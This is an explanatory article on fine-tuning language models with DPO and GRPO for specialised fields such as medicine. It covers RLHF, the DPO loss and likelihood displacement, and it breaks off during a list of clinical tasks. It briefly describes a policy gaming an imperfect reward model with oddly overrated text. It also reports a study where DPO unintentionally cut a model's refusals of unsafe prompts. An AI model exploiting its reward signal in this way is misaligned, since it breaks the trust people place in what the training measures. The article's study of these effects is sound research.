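# Direct preference optimisation and group relative policy optimisation for adapting language models to specialised domains

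## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, domain adaptation and three meanings of generalisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are methods for fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further after it has learned to predict text. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better, while GRPO uses numerical scores for several answers that the model has just produced. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became widely known through ChatGPT. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO. Developers now use both methods to adapt general models to specialised fields, especially medicine, where a model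 may have to read clinical notes, name a diagnosis or estimate a number.

Advocates of the two methods often say that the adapted model still generalises. Whether it does depends on what it is tested on, and partly on which parts of RLHF the method keeps.

### Probabilities of answers, and supervised fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Software adds logarithms instead, which comes to the same thing. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* of *n* tokens:

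$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 therefore has a probability of 0.36. Even an excellent answer of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability, so training methods use the change in an answer's probability, or how it compares with that of another answer. The symbol π stands for the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

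After pretraining, a model only continues text. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers usually correct this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts, each with a desired answer, and adjust the model's weights to raise the sum above for those answers. The loss excludes the prompt's tokens (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*), so the model learns to write replies rather than predict questions.

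SFT trains a model to imitate example answers, which has limits. It raises the probability of every token in the example answer, whether the token is part of the diagnosis or of a stock phrase. The training data do not label tempting wrong answers as wrong. Because probabilities must sum to one, making the example answers more likely also makes other answers less likely overall. Xiao and Zhu warn that heavy SFT can cause overfitting and the loss of earlier knowledge, and they recommend early stopping and small learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Lambert reports that the open model OLMo 2 had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT, thirty times smaller.

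### The three stages of RLHF

OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired labellers.

The second stage replaced writing with judging. For some 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. OpenAI then trained a reward model on these pairs: a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the reward, in place of next-token probabilities. No labeller ever supplied such a number. The link between numbers and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical formula for paired contests:

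$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 to about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(*r* of the preferred answer − *r* of the rejected answer). Only differences enter the formula, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. The formula also treats disagreement between labellers as noise around one underlying scale of quality. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only 72.6 per cent of the time.

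In the third stage the policy writes answers to new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, without human labels), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. Left alone, that process would run to extremes. The reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it was trained on, and a policy that chases the score can end up with odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. The objective therefore has a second term:

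$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own answers. In the second, π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of log π(*y*|*x*) − log π_ref(*y*|*x*). If the reference model would give an answer with probability 0.02 and the policy now gives it with probability 0.2, the log ratio is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.23 from that answer's reward. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small one lets it move further away to increase reward. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable and stops it from collapsing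 onto a few high-scoring answers.

InstructGPT pursued this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A reward of 0.7 may be good for a hard prompt and mediocre for an easy one, so PPO uses the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an answer did than expected. The expectation comes from another neural network, the value network, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Once a token's probability has moved past a set ratio in the desired direction (20 per cent, say), PPO gives no incentive to move it further until the policy has produced a new batch of answers. This cap restrains each step, but many small steps can still take the policy far from its starting point, so the KL penalty controls the total distance.

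PPO-based RLHF involves four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. Training updates the policy and the value network together, while the other two stay frozen. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the value network is typically as large as the policy.

### What DPO and GRPO remove

DPO removes the reward model, the value network and all sampling during training. It uses a mathematical link between a reward and its optimal policy to train the policy directly on preference pairs, with a loss much like the one used to train a reward model. DPO still needs the reference model, but that model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers never change, so developers can compute them once, store them and remove the model from memory.

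GRPO removes only the value network. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers, scores them all and uses the group's average score as the baseline for the advantage. It still generates text throughout training and still needs a reward, either from a learned model or from a rule, such as checking whether the answer matches the known result.

| Method | Models in use during training | Source of the answers | Source of the judgement |
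|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Policy, reference model, reward model, value network | The policy, during training | Learned reward model |
| DPO | Policy, reference model | A fixed set of pairs | Labels in the pairs |
| GRPO | Policy, reference model, and a reward model unless a rule gives the reward | The policy, during training, in groups | Reward model or rule |

GRPO can require even fewer models. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), a variant of GRPO, omits the KL term for simplicity and to save memory, and Lambert notes that many training programs for reasoning models now switch it off. If a rule also supplies the reward, the policy is the only model left. Any older abilities the model keeps after such training cannot be attributed to a KL penalty.

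GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm, although short descriptions often present both it and DPO as free of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* introduces GRPO as a reinforcement learning algorithm, and it follows the same cycle of sampling, scoring and updating as PPO. DPO does without reinforcement learning in the ordinary sense, and Rafailov and colleagues describe it that way. However, it aims at the same KL-penalised objective, and Xiao and Zhu suggest that it can broadly be viewed as offline reinforcement learning.

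"Offline" here means that the training answers are a fixed set collected beforehand. PPO and GRPO are on-policy: they learn from answers generated by the current model or a version a few steps old. Offline training takes less computing time because it avoids generating text, which is slow. It is also easier to repeat, and someone can check the data before training starts. However, the data match the policy less well as training changes it. In the original DPO recipe, both answers in a pair come from the reference model, so they resemble what the policy would write only at the start. Many public preference sets come from other models, so the mismatch exists from the first step. On-policy training provides feedback on the model's current mistakes. It also tends to change the model locally, because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives with some frequency, whereas a fixed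 data set can pull the model towards text it would hardly ever produce. On-policy training takes more computing time, though, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce if no answer in the group is any good.

Lambert interprets the controlled comparisons in general preference training as showing that DPO performs slightly worse than on-policy methods, and adds that the choice of data often matters far more than the choice of algorithm.

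### Adapting a model to a specialised field

Domain adaptation means changing a general model so that it does better in one field. DPO and GRPO are newer methods for doing this and usually build on older ones. In continued pretraining, developers train the model further on next-token prediction, using raw text from the field such as journal articles, guidelines or clinical notes. This teaches the model vocabulary and facts without labelled answers, but it does not teach the model to answer questions. SFT on prompts and answers from the field teaches the model to answer questions and also sets the format of its output.

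Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) specifies which weights to train but not the training objective, so developers can combine it with SFT, DPO or GRPO. It freezes the original weights, adds the product *BA* of two thin matrices to a weight matrix *W*, and trains only those two matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, about 16.8 million numbers, thin matrices of rank 16 hold about 131,000, less than 1 per cent of that number. With DPO and GRPO, switching off the added matrices restores the starting model, which can serve as the reference model without a second copy. Training few weights does not guarantee small changes in behaviour, because *BA* acts on every prompt, including those unrelated to medicine.

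In a typical sequence, SFT on clinical data is followed by DPO or GRPO, with the resulting SFT model as the reference model. If SFT damaged the model's general abilities, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the damaged version. A study that measures forgetting only from the start of the DPO or GRPO stage will not detect that loss.

### Three tests of generalisation

A model generalises if it does well on material it was not trained on, but that material can be unfamiliar in different ways. The differences are easier to see in a hypothetical example, in which a hospital trains a model to read the nurse's note on each patient arriving in its emergency department and assign an urgency level from 1 to 5.

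The same-source test uses new cases from the source of the training data, which here means notes from the same hospital about patients who are not in the training set. The data must be split by patient, not by note, or notes about the same patient could end up in both the training and test sets. InstructGPT's developers similarly split their prompts by user.

The other-source test keeps the field and the task the same but uses notes from a second hospital, which has different abbreviations, a different mix of patients and perhaps a different way of assigning levels. Such a difference between training data and later data is called distribution shift.

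The general-abilities test checks whether the model can still do other tasks it could do before adaptation, such as explaining a drug interaction, translating a discharge letter or working out a dose. This test also needs a score for the original model, because it measures the change.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose nurses at the first hospital write the name of the resuscitation bay in the notes of the sickest patients. A model that relies on this name will do very well on new patients there but badly at the second hospital, where the bay has another name. A second model might learn the clinical signs and do well at both hospitals but, after training on thousands of one-digit answers, reply "3" to a translation request. A third, trained so lightly that it has barely changed, would keep all its general abilities but be useless for triage.

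The terms used in papers do not always show which kind of generalisation the researchers tested. *DeepSeekMath* reports better "out-of-domain performance" during reinforcement learning, but that phrase alone could have either of the last two meanings.

Real experiments show the same separation. Lambert describes a study by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to navigate city streets from written instructions. The training instructions used compass directions, and the shifted test used left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on the shifted test from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, while SFT cut it from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent despite improving performance under the training conditions. Judged only on a test from the same source as the training data, the SFT run would have looked like a success. The result favours on-policy training, so it is more relevant to GRPO than to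 DPO. Swapping one set of commands for another is also a cleaner and more abrupt change than moving from one hospital to another.

InstructGPT was an early sign that reinforcement learning from human feedback can weaken a model's general abilities. Its performance on public language-processing benchmarks fell during PPO training, despite a KL penalty at every token. To repair the loss, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage.

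## How DPO learns from pairs of answers

DPO relies on the exact solution to RLHF's KL-penalised objective, in which an answer's reward determines how far its probability should move from the probability the reference model gives it. Rafailov and colleagues inverted this relation to compute the reward from the probabilities.

### From the objective to the loss

For a single prompt *x*, the policy should maximise the average, over its own answers, of the reward minus β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation:

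$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

Moving the reward inside the logarithm puts π_ref(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β) in the denominator. These values do not sum to one over all answers, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their sum, *Z*(*x*), gives a proper distribution:

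$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The expression to minimise now equals KL(π‖π\*) − log *Z*(*x*). Because *Z*(*x*) does not depend on the policy, the optimal policy is the one that minimises the KL divergence. That policy is π\*, for which the divergence reaches its minimum of zero.

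Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.4, and their rewards are 0 and 0.1. If β is 0.1, the exponential multiplies B's probability by about 2.7, which becomes 0.64 after rescaling. If β is 1, B's probability rises only to 0.42.

Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*) for a real model, since it is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens. DPO gets round this by solving the formula for the reward:

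$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log *Z*(*x*), so the term cancels. What remains is to put the policy under training, π_θ, in place of the unknown π\*, and to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With *y_w* for the preferred answer and *y_l* for the rejected one, the loss is:

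$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the loss used to train a reward model, with the reward replaced by β log(π_θ/π_ref). The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Computing the loss for a pair requires only four log-probabilities, those of both answers under the policy and under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that any reward function can be put in this form by subtracting an amount that depends only on the prompt, and that this subtraction changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

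The derivation depends on four assumptions. The reference model must give every answer a probability above zero, which language models do in principle. People's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The policy must be able to represent any distribution, although a real network uses the same weights for all prompts and answers. The data must contain enough pairs to determine the policy, because the loss constrains only the answers that occur in them.

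That last assumption affects claims about generalisation. RLHF with PPO measures the policy's distance from the reference model on answers the policy has just generated. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the constraint in DPO as only implicit. DPO applies it through the log-ratios of the answers in the data set, and no term in the loss measures how the policy has changed on other prompts.

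### The gradient and the role of β

The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each update, shows what training does with a pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each update pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, both with weight σ(−margin). At the start, the policy and reference model are identical, so the margin is 0, the loss is 0.69 and the weight is 0.5. The weight approaches 1 for pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round and 0 for pairs it already separates well. In the original experiments, a simpler loss without this weight could make the model degenerate. However, *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that mislabelled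 pairs also receive strong updates, because they look like pairs that the policy has ranked wrongly.

In the loss, β sets how much the two log-ratios must differ before a pair's weight becomes small. Giving a recorded choice a probability of 90 per cent takes a margin, which is β times that difference, of about 2.2. The log-ratios must therefore differ by about 22 when β is 0.1 and by about 4.4 when β is 0.5. A smaller β thus permits a larger departure from the reference model, as in RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries.

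If three quarters of people preferred one answer and the data recorded all their votes, the best margin would be log 3, about 1.1. But most data sets contain each pair only once, with a single label. A larger margin always lowers the loss on such a pair, so no finite margin is best.

DPO's formula doesn't allow for ties, so it is poorly suited to pairs of equal quality. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, had a translation model write 32 translations of each sentence. They built clear pairs from the best and worst translations and tied pairs from the two closest in quality. Adding the tied pairs kept the policy nearer to the reference model but lowered translation quality. The developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar responses, and those of Qwen2 paired only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

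### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled task, GPT-2-large continued film reviews, and a classifier's score for positive sentiment served as the reward. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL distance from the reference model, even compared with a PPO run that had direct access to the classifier's scores.

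For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 compared each model's output with a summary written by a person. DPO won about 61 per cent of the comparisons and PPO 57 per cent. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. On the third task, dialogue, DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the preferred answers in the data set. The evidence against PPO is weaker there, because the researchers could not get the available PPO model to beat even the untuned Pythia-2.8B, from which they had built their DPO model.

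They also tested the Reddit-trained summarisers on news articles, a different source of text. DPO won 36 per cent of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26 per cent, so DPO kept its lead, but both policies lost most of the time. They called this initial evidence and left open how DPO generalises out of distribution compared with training on an explicit reward. Later work on domain shift took up that question. They did not test whether the models had kept their general abilities.

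### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3. The log-ratios differ by 5, so the margin is 0.5, the modelled probability of the recorded choice is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. If training had instead lowered the two log-probabilities by 4 and 9 respectively, the difference and the loss would be the same.

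| | Log-ratio of preferred answer | Log-ratio of rejected answer | Margin | Loss | Preferred answer compared with reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended result | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | About 7 times more likely |
| Displacement | −4 | −9 | 0.5 | 0.47 | About 55 times less likely |

Several groups had already observed this fall in the preferred answer's probability when Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Since probabilities sum to one, other answers must gain the probability that the preferred one loses. The displacement is benign if those answers are just as good and catastrophic if they are much worse.

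Some of the fall in the likelihood of preferred answers can be a matter of arithmetic. If supervised fine-tuning has taught the reference model to reproduce the preferred answers, those answers behave like samples from it. Over such samples, the average log-ratio of policy to reference probability equals minus a KL divergence, so it can never be positive. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the policy moves to 0.9 and 0.1. The average log-ratio over the reference model's samples is then −0.51, although one of the answers has become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that earlier researchers concluded from this argument that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of preferred answers. That conclusion holds only to the extent that the reference model matches the distribution of preferred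 answers.

The size of the effect varies. *ACPO* (2026) tracked the implicit rewards during standard DPO of a model that handles both images and text. The reward for preferred answers rose early, then declined to about +2, while the reward for rejected answers ended at −25. Nearly all of the margin of 27 came from making the rejected answers less likely, but the preferred answers were still more likely than at the start. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that displacement also occurs on test data outside the training set.

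### Why nearly identical answers are the hardest case

To rule out complications, Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability shifted mostly to other spellings such as "yes", which is harmless.

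Their explanation starts from how a language model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and takes its inner product with a vector for each token. A one-dimensional example shows how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it answer "Yes". "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, and each word's score is its position times a hidden value. Training shifts the hidden value in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is +1. A shift of 1 changes the three scores by −2, −1 and +1. The score for "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the score for "Yes" rises relative to both.

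By the same arithmetic, a model that represented urgency levels 1 to 5 along a line could shift towards 1 when trained to prefer 4 over 5. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments used words and free text, not numeric predictions.

Longer answers add a further problem. Take two triage reports that agree word for word except that one gives level 3 and the other level 4:

- **Before the digit**, the tokens and their context are the same in both answers, so their probabilities cancel out of the loss.
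- **At the digit**, training raises "3" relative to "4".
- **After the digit**, training raises the remaining words where they follow "3" and lowers the same words where they follow "4". The two contexts have almost the same hidden embeddings, so the downward push can carry over to the preferred report.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO tends to lower performance in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct. The problem matters more there than in open conversation, where many replies are acceptable.

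For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measured similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If *H_w* and *H_l* are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected answer, then:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general preference data set, by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher the score, the further the probability of the preferred answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring group it rose. Edit distance, the number of changes that turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, although Pal and colleagues had proposed it as a cause in 2024. Similarity between the model's internal representations of the two answers therefore matters more than shared wording. The result is weak evidence about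 pairs that differ by one digit, because different models wrote the answers in UltraFeedback and such close pairs must be rare.

The consequences were more serious in a test on safety training, where researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt and labelled refusals as better. For over 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO cut the refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, although the training was meant only to teach the model to refuse. A medical data set could carry a similar risk if both answers give the right diagnosis in slightly different words.

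### Why repeated passes can ruin a model

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) identified another cause, the squeezing effect. A gradient step that lowers one token's probability raises the scores of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable token gains most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and one large step pushes down the last. The new values are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The most probable token has gained 0.10, mostly from the two middle tokens, while the rejected token has lost less than 0.01. If the preferred answer uses one of the middle tokens, its probability falls too. DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, but this does not always outweigh the squeezing effect.

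The effect is strongest when the rejected answer is already improbable, and each further epoch, or pass over the same pairs, makes that answer even less probable. The fading weight in the gradient does little to slow this. With β at 0.1, the weight is still 0.12, about a quarter of its starting value, when the rejected answer has become almost 500 million times less likely relative to the preferred one.

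Ren and Sutherland tracked this process over eight epochs of DPO on 5,000 pairs, using models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Preferred answers, rejected answers and paraphrases of both became less likely. Probability shifted to the text a model produces when it always chooses the most probable next token, and the log-probability of that text rose from −113 to −63. This text is not necessarily a good answer, and they suggest that this concentration of probability explains why some models start repeating phrases.

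DPO can fail outright. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained Llama-2 (7B) with one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, and could not evaluate its outputs. DPO also collapsed over several epochs in a comparison on fertility records, described in a later section.

Fresh pairs sampled from the current policy should reduce squeezing, because their rejected answers are not improbable under that policy. Similarity between the two answers can still cause problems, as it did in the refusal experiment, where the model had written both answers itself. GRPO also pushes down bad answers, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the analysis to it.

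### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to choose the pairs more carefully. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and DPO then raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked, but when they kept more, the rate dropped again. Few clinical projects have enough data to discard so much of it.

Other researchers changed the loss to protect the preferred answer. DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues, subtracts a penalty as soon as that answer becomes less likely than under the reference model:

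$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \lambda \max\!\left(0,\, \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right]\right)$$

With λ at 5, log-ratios of +2 and −3 still give a loss of 0.47, but −4 and −9 now give 1.70. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the penalty becomes large only when the preferred answer's probability is close to zero, and that rejected answers still dominate training.

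Adding an SFT loss on the preferred answers has a similar purpose, with mixed results. It prevented the drop in refusals, although filtering raised the refusal rate further. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), DPO with this added loss had a length-corrected win rate of 4.3 per cent, against 9.4 per cent for plain DPO. The paper's own method, which keeps difficult pairs instead of filtering them out, scored higher than both.

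Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, so that the rejected answers were no longer improbable when DPO began. The resulting model was slightly worse than the usual one before DPO, but after four epochs of DPO it won 69 per cent of comparisons with ChatGPT as judge and 60 per cent with Claude.

Several proposals from 2026 restrain the downward push or its effects:

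- *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) eases off once a rejected answer is already very improbable.
- *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) penalises the reference model's own most probable answer, towards which squeezing tends to move probability. Confusingly, its abbreviation, DPOP, is also that of DPO-Positive.
- *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves sharply, and changes the optimiser to dampen them.
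- *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the original objective with other measures of distance.

It might be a mistake to stop lowering the probability of rejected answers altogether. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two halves of the DPO loss and found that learning from rejected answers helped with unfamiliar data later in training. This may partly explain why DPO generalises better than SFT in some settings.

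### KTO and ORPO

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) changes the data. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replaced pairs with single answers labelled good or bad, which is often the form that feedback takes in practice. The loss compares each answer's log-ratio with a baseline *z*₀, an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model. For a good answer it is:

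$$\lambda\Big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\log \tfrac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z_0)\big)\Big]$$

For a bad answer the sign inside σ is reversed, and a separate λ for each label can compensate for an imbalance between them.

After one epoch on UltraFeedback, the same 7-billion-parameter model solved 53.5 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K when trained with KTO and 40.0 per cent when trained with DPO. KTO reached 50.0 per cent with only one answer per prompt, which halved the data. KTO's gradient vanishes for answers with extreme log-ratios, which protects against wrong labels but can also prevent the model from learning hard cases that it needs.

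KTO offers little protection against displacement. With β at 0.1, λ at 1 and the baseline at zero, log-ratios of +2 for the good answer and −3 for the bad one give a combined loss of 0.876. Log-ratios of −4 and −9 give 0.888, which is only slightly higher even though both answers have become less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that too high a learning rate lowers the probabilities of good and bad answers together.

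Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) changes the loss and merges two training stages. Hong and colleagues observed that SFT on preferred answers also makes rejected answers more likely, since both are in the same style. They therefore added a preference term to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds} = \frac{P}{1-P}$$

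Here *P* is the answer's probability, averaged per token so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. ORPO needs neither a reference model nor a separate SFT stage. The SFT term directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer, which counteracts displacement. But without a reference model, the loss does not account for the model's earlier behaviour.

On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, the small model Phi-2 won 71.8 per cent of comparisons after ORPO and 50.6 per cent after SFT and DPO. In the GSM8K comparison by Ethayarajh and colleagues, ORPO scored 36.5 per cent, below both DPO and the SFT model that all the methods started from.

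## Making preference pairs in medicine, and what DPO gained from them

DPO can learn from any difference between the preferred and the rejected answers, whether or not it matters medically. If specialists wrote all the preferred answers and a chatbot wrote all the rejected ones, the policy can lower its loss by copying the specialists' tone. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived a formula that shows why. For a prompt *x*, let π_w(*y*|*x*) be the frequency of answer *y* among the preferred answers and π_l(*y*|*x*) its frequency among the rejected ones. If the two sides of each pair are independent, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is:

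$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

An answer equally common among the preferred and rejected answers keeps its original weight. If an answer is twice as common among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones and β is 0.1, the formula multiplies its weight by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, before rescaling. Real training stops well short of that optimum but moves in the same direction. The formula has no term for medical correctness, which has to come from how people build the pairs.

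### Where the two answers come from

The simplest pairs come from expert labels. A doctor assigns each case to a category, which becomes the preferred answer, and a category the doctor did not choose becomes the rejected one. Experts can also judge longer answers. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2025), their preferences covered both the reasoning and the treatment decision.

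Multiple-choice exams provide ready-made wrong answers. *MedLLM* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) paired the correct answer to each question with every incorrect option. Examiners write these options to look plausible, so the pairs teach distinctions that students find difficult, but the pairs cover only the mistakes the examiners thought of.

A weaker model can write rejected answers in any quantity. *PrivMedChat* (2026) trained a reward model on physicians' replies paired with replies from Llama-3.1-8B, which was instructed to behave like a non-expert. A filter removed pairs that were too similar, and an optional second filter scored answers partly on their density of medical terms. Pairs like these may teach a model to sound like a doctor, because tone and vocabulary distinguish the physicians' replies from the model's as reliably as the quality of the advice does.

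A model's own errors are closer to what it needs to unlearn, but using them requires correct answers to check against. Researchers can also create a pair by editing one answer, either adding a mistake to a correct answer or correcting a faulty one. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) recommends correcting the model's own answer by replacing only the clinically wrong phrases. When reference answers were used as the preferred answers instead, DPO rewarded their style, and the model got better at distinguishing preferred from rejected answers while its clinical accuracy stalled. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) similarly removes differences in wording between the model's report and the true one before training. Both methods risk likelihood displacement,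 which is most likely when the two answers are nearly identical.

A rejected answer can be correct. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) used doctors' original replies as the rejected answers and more soothing rewrites as the preferred ones.

### SFT and DPO on four clinical tasks

In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO. They used two small open models, Llama3 8B and Mistral 7B, and fewer than 5,000 training examples per task, since a single hospital could rarely collect more. Both methods used the same preferred answers, and DPO started from the best SFT model.

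- **Clinical reasoning** used questions on diagnosis and treatment from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions. The researchers removed the answer options, so the models had to write their own answers, which physicians graded. There were 4,095 training questions and 410 test questions.
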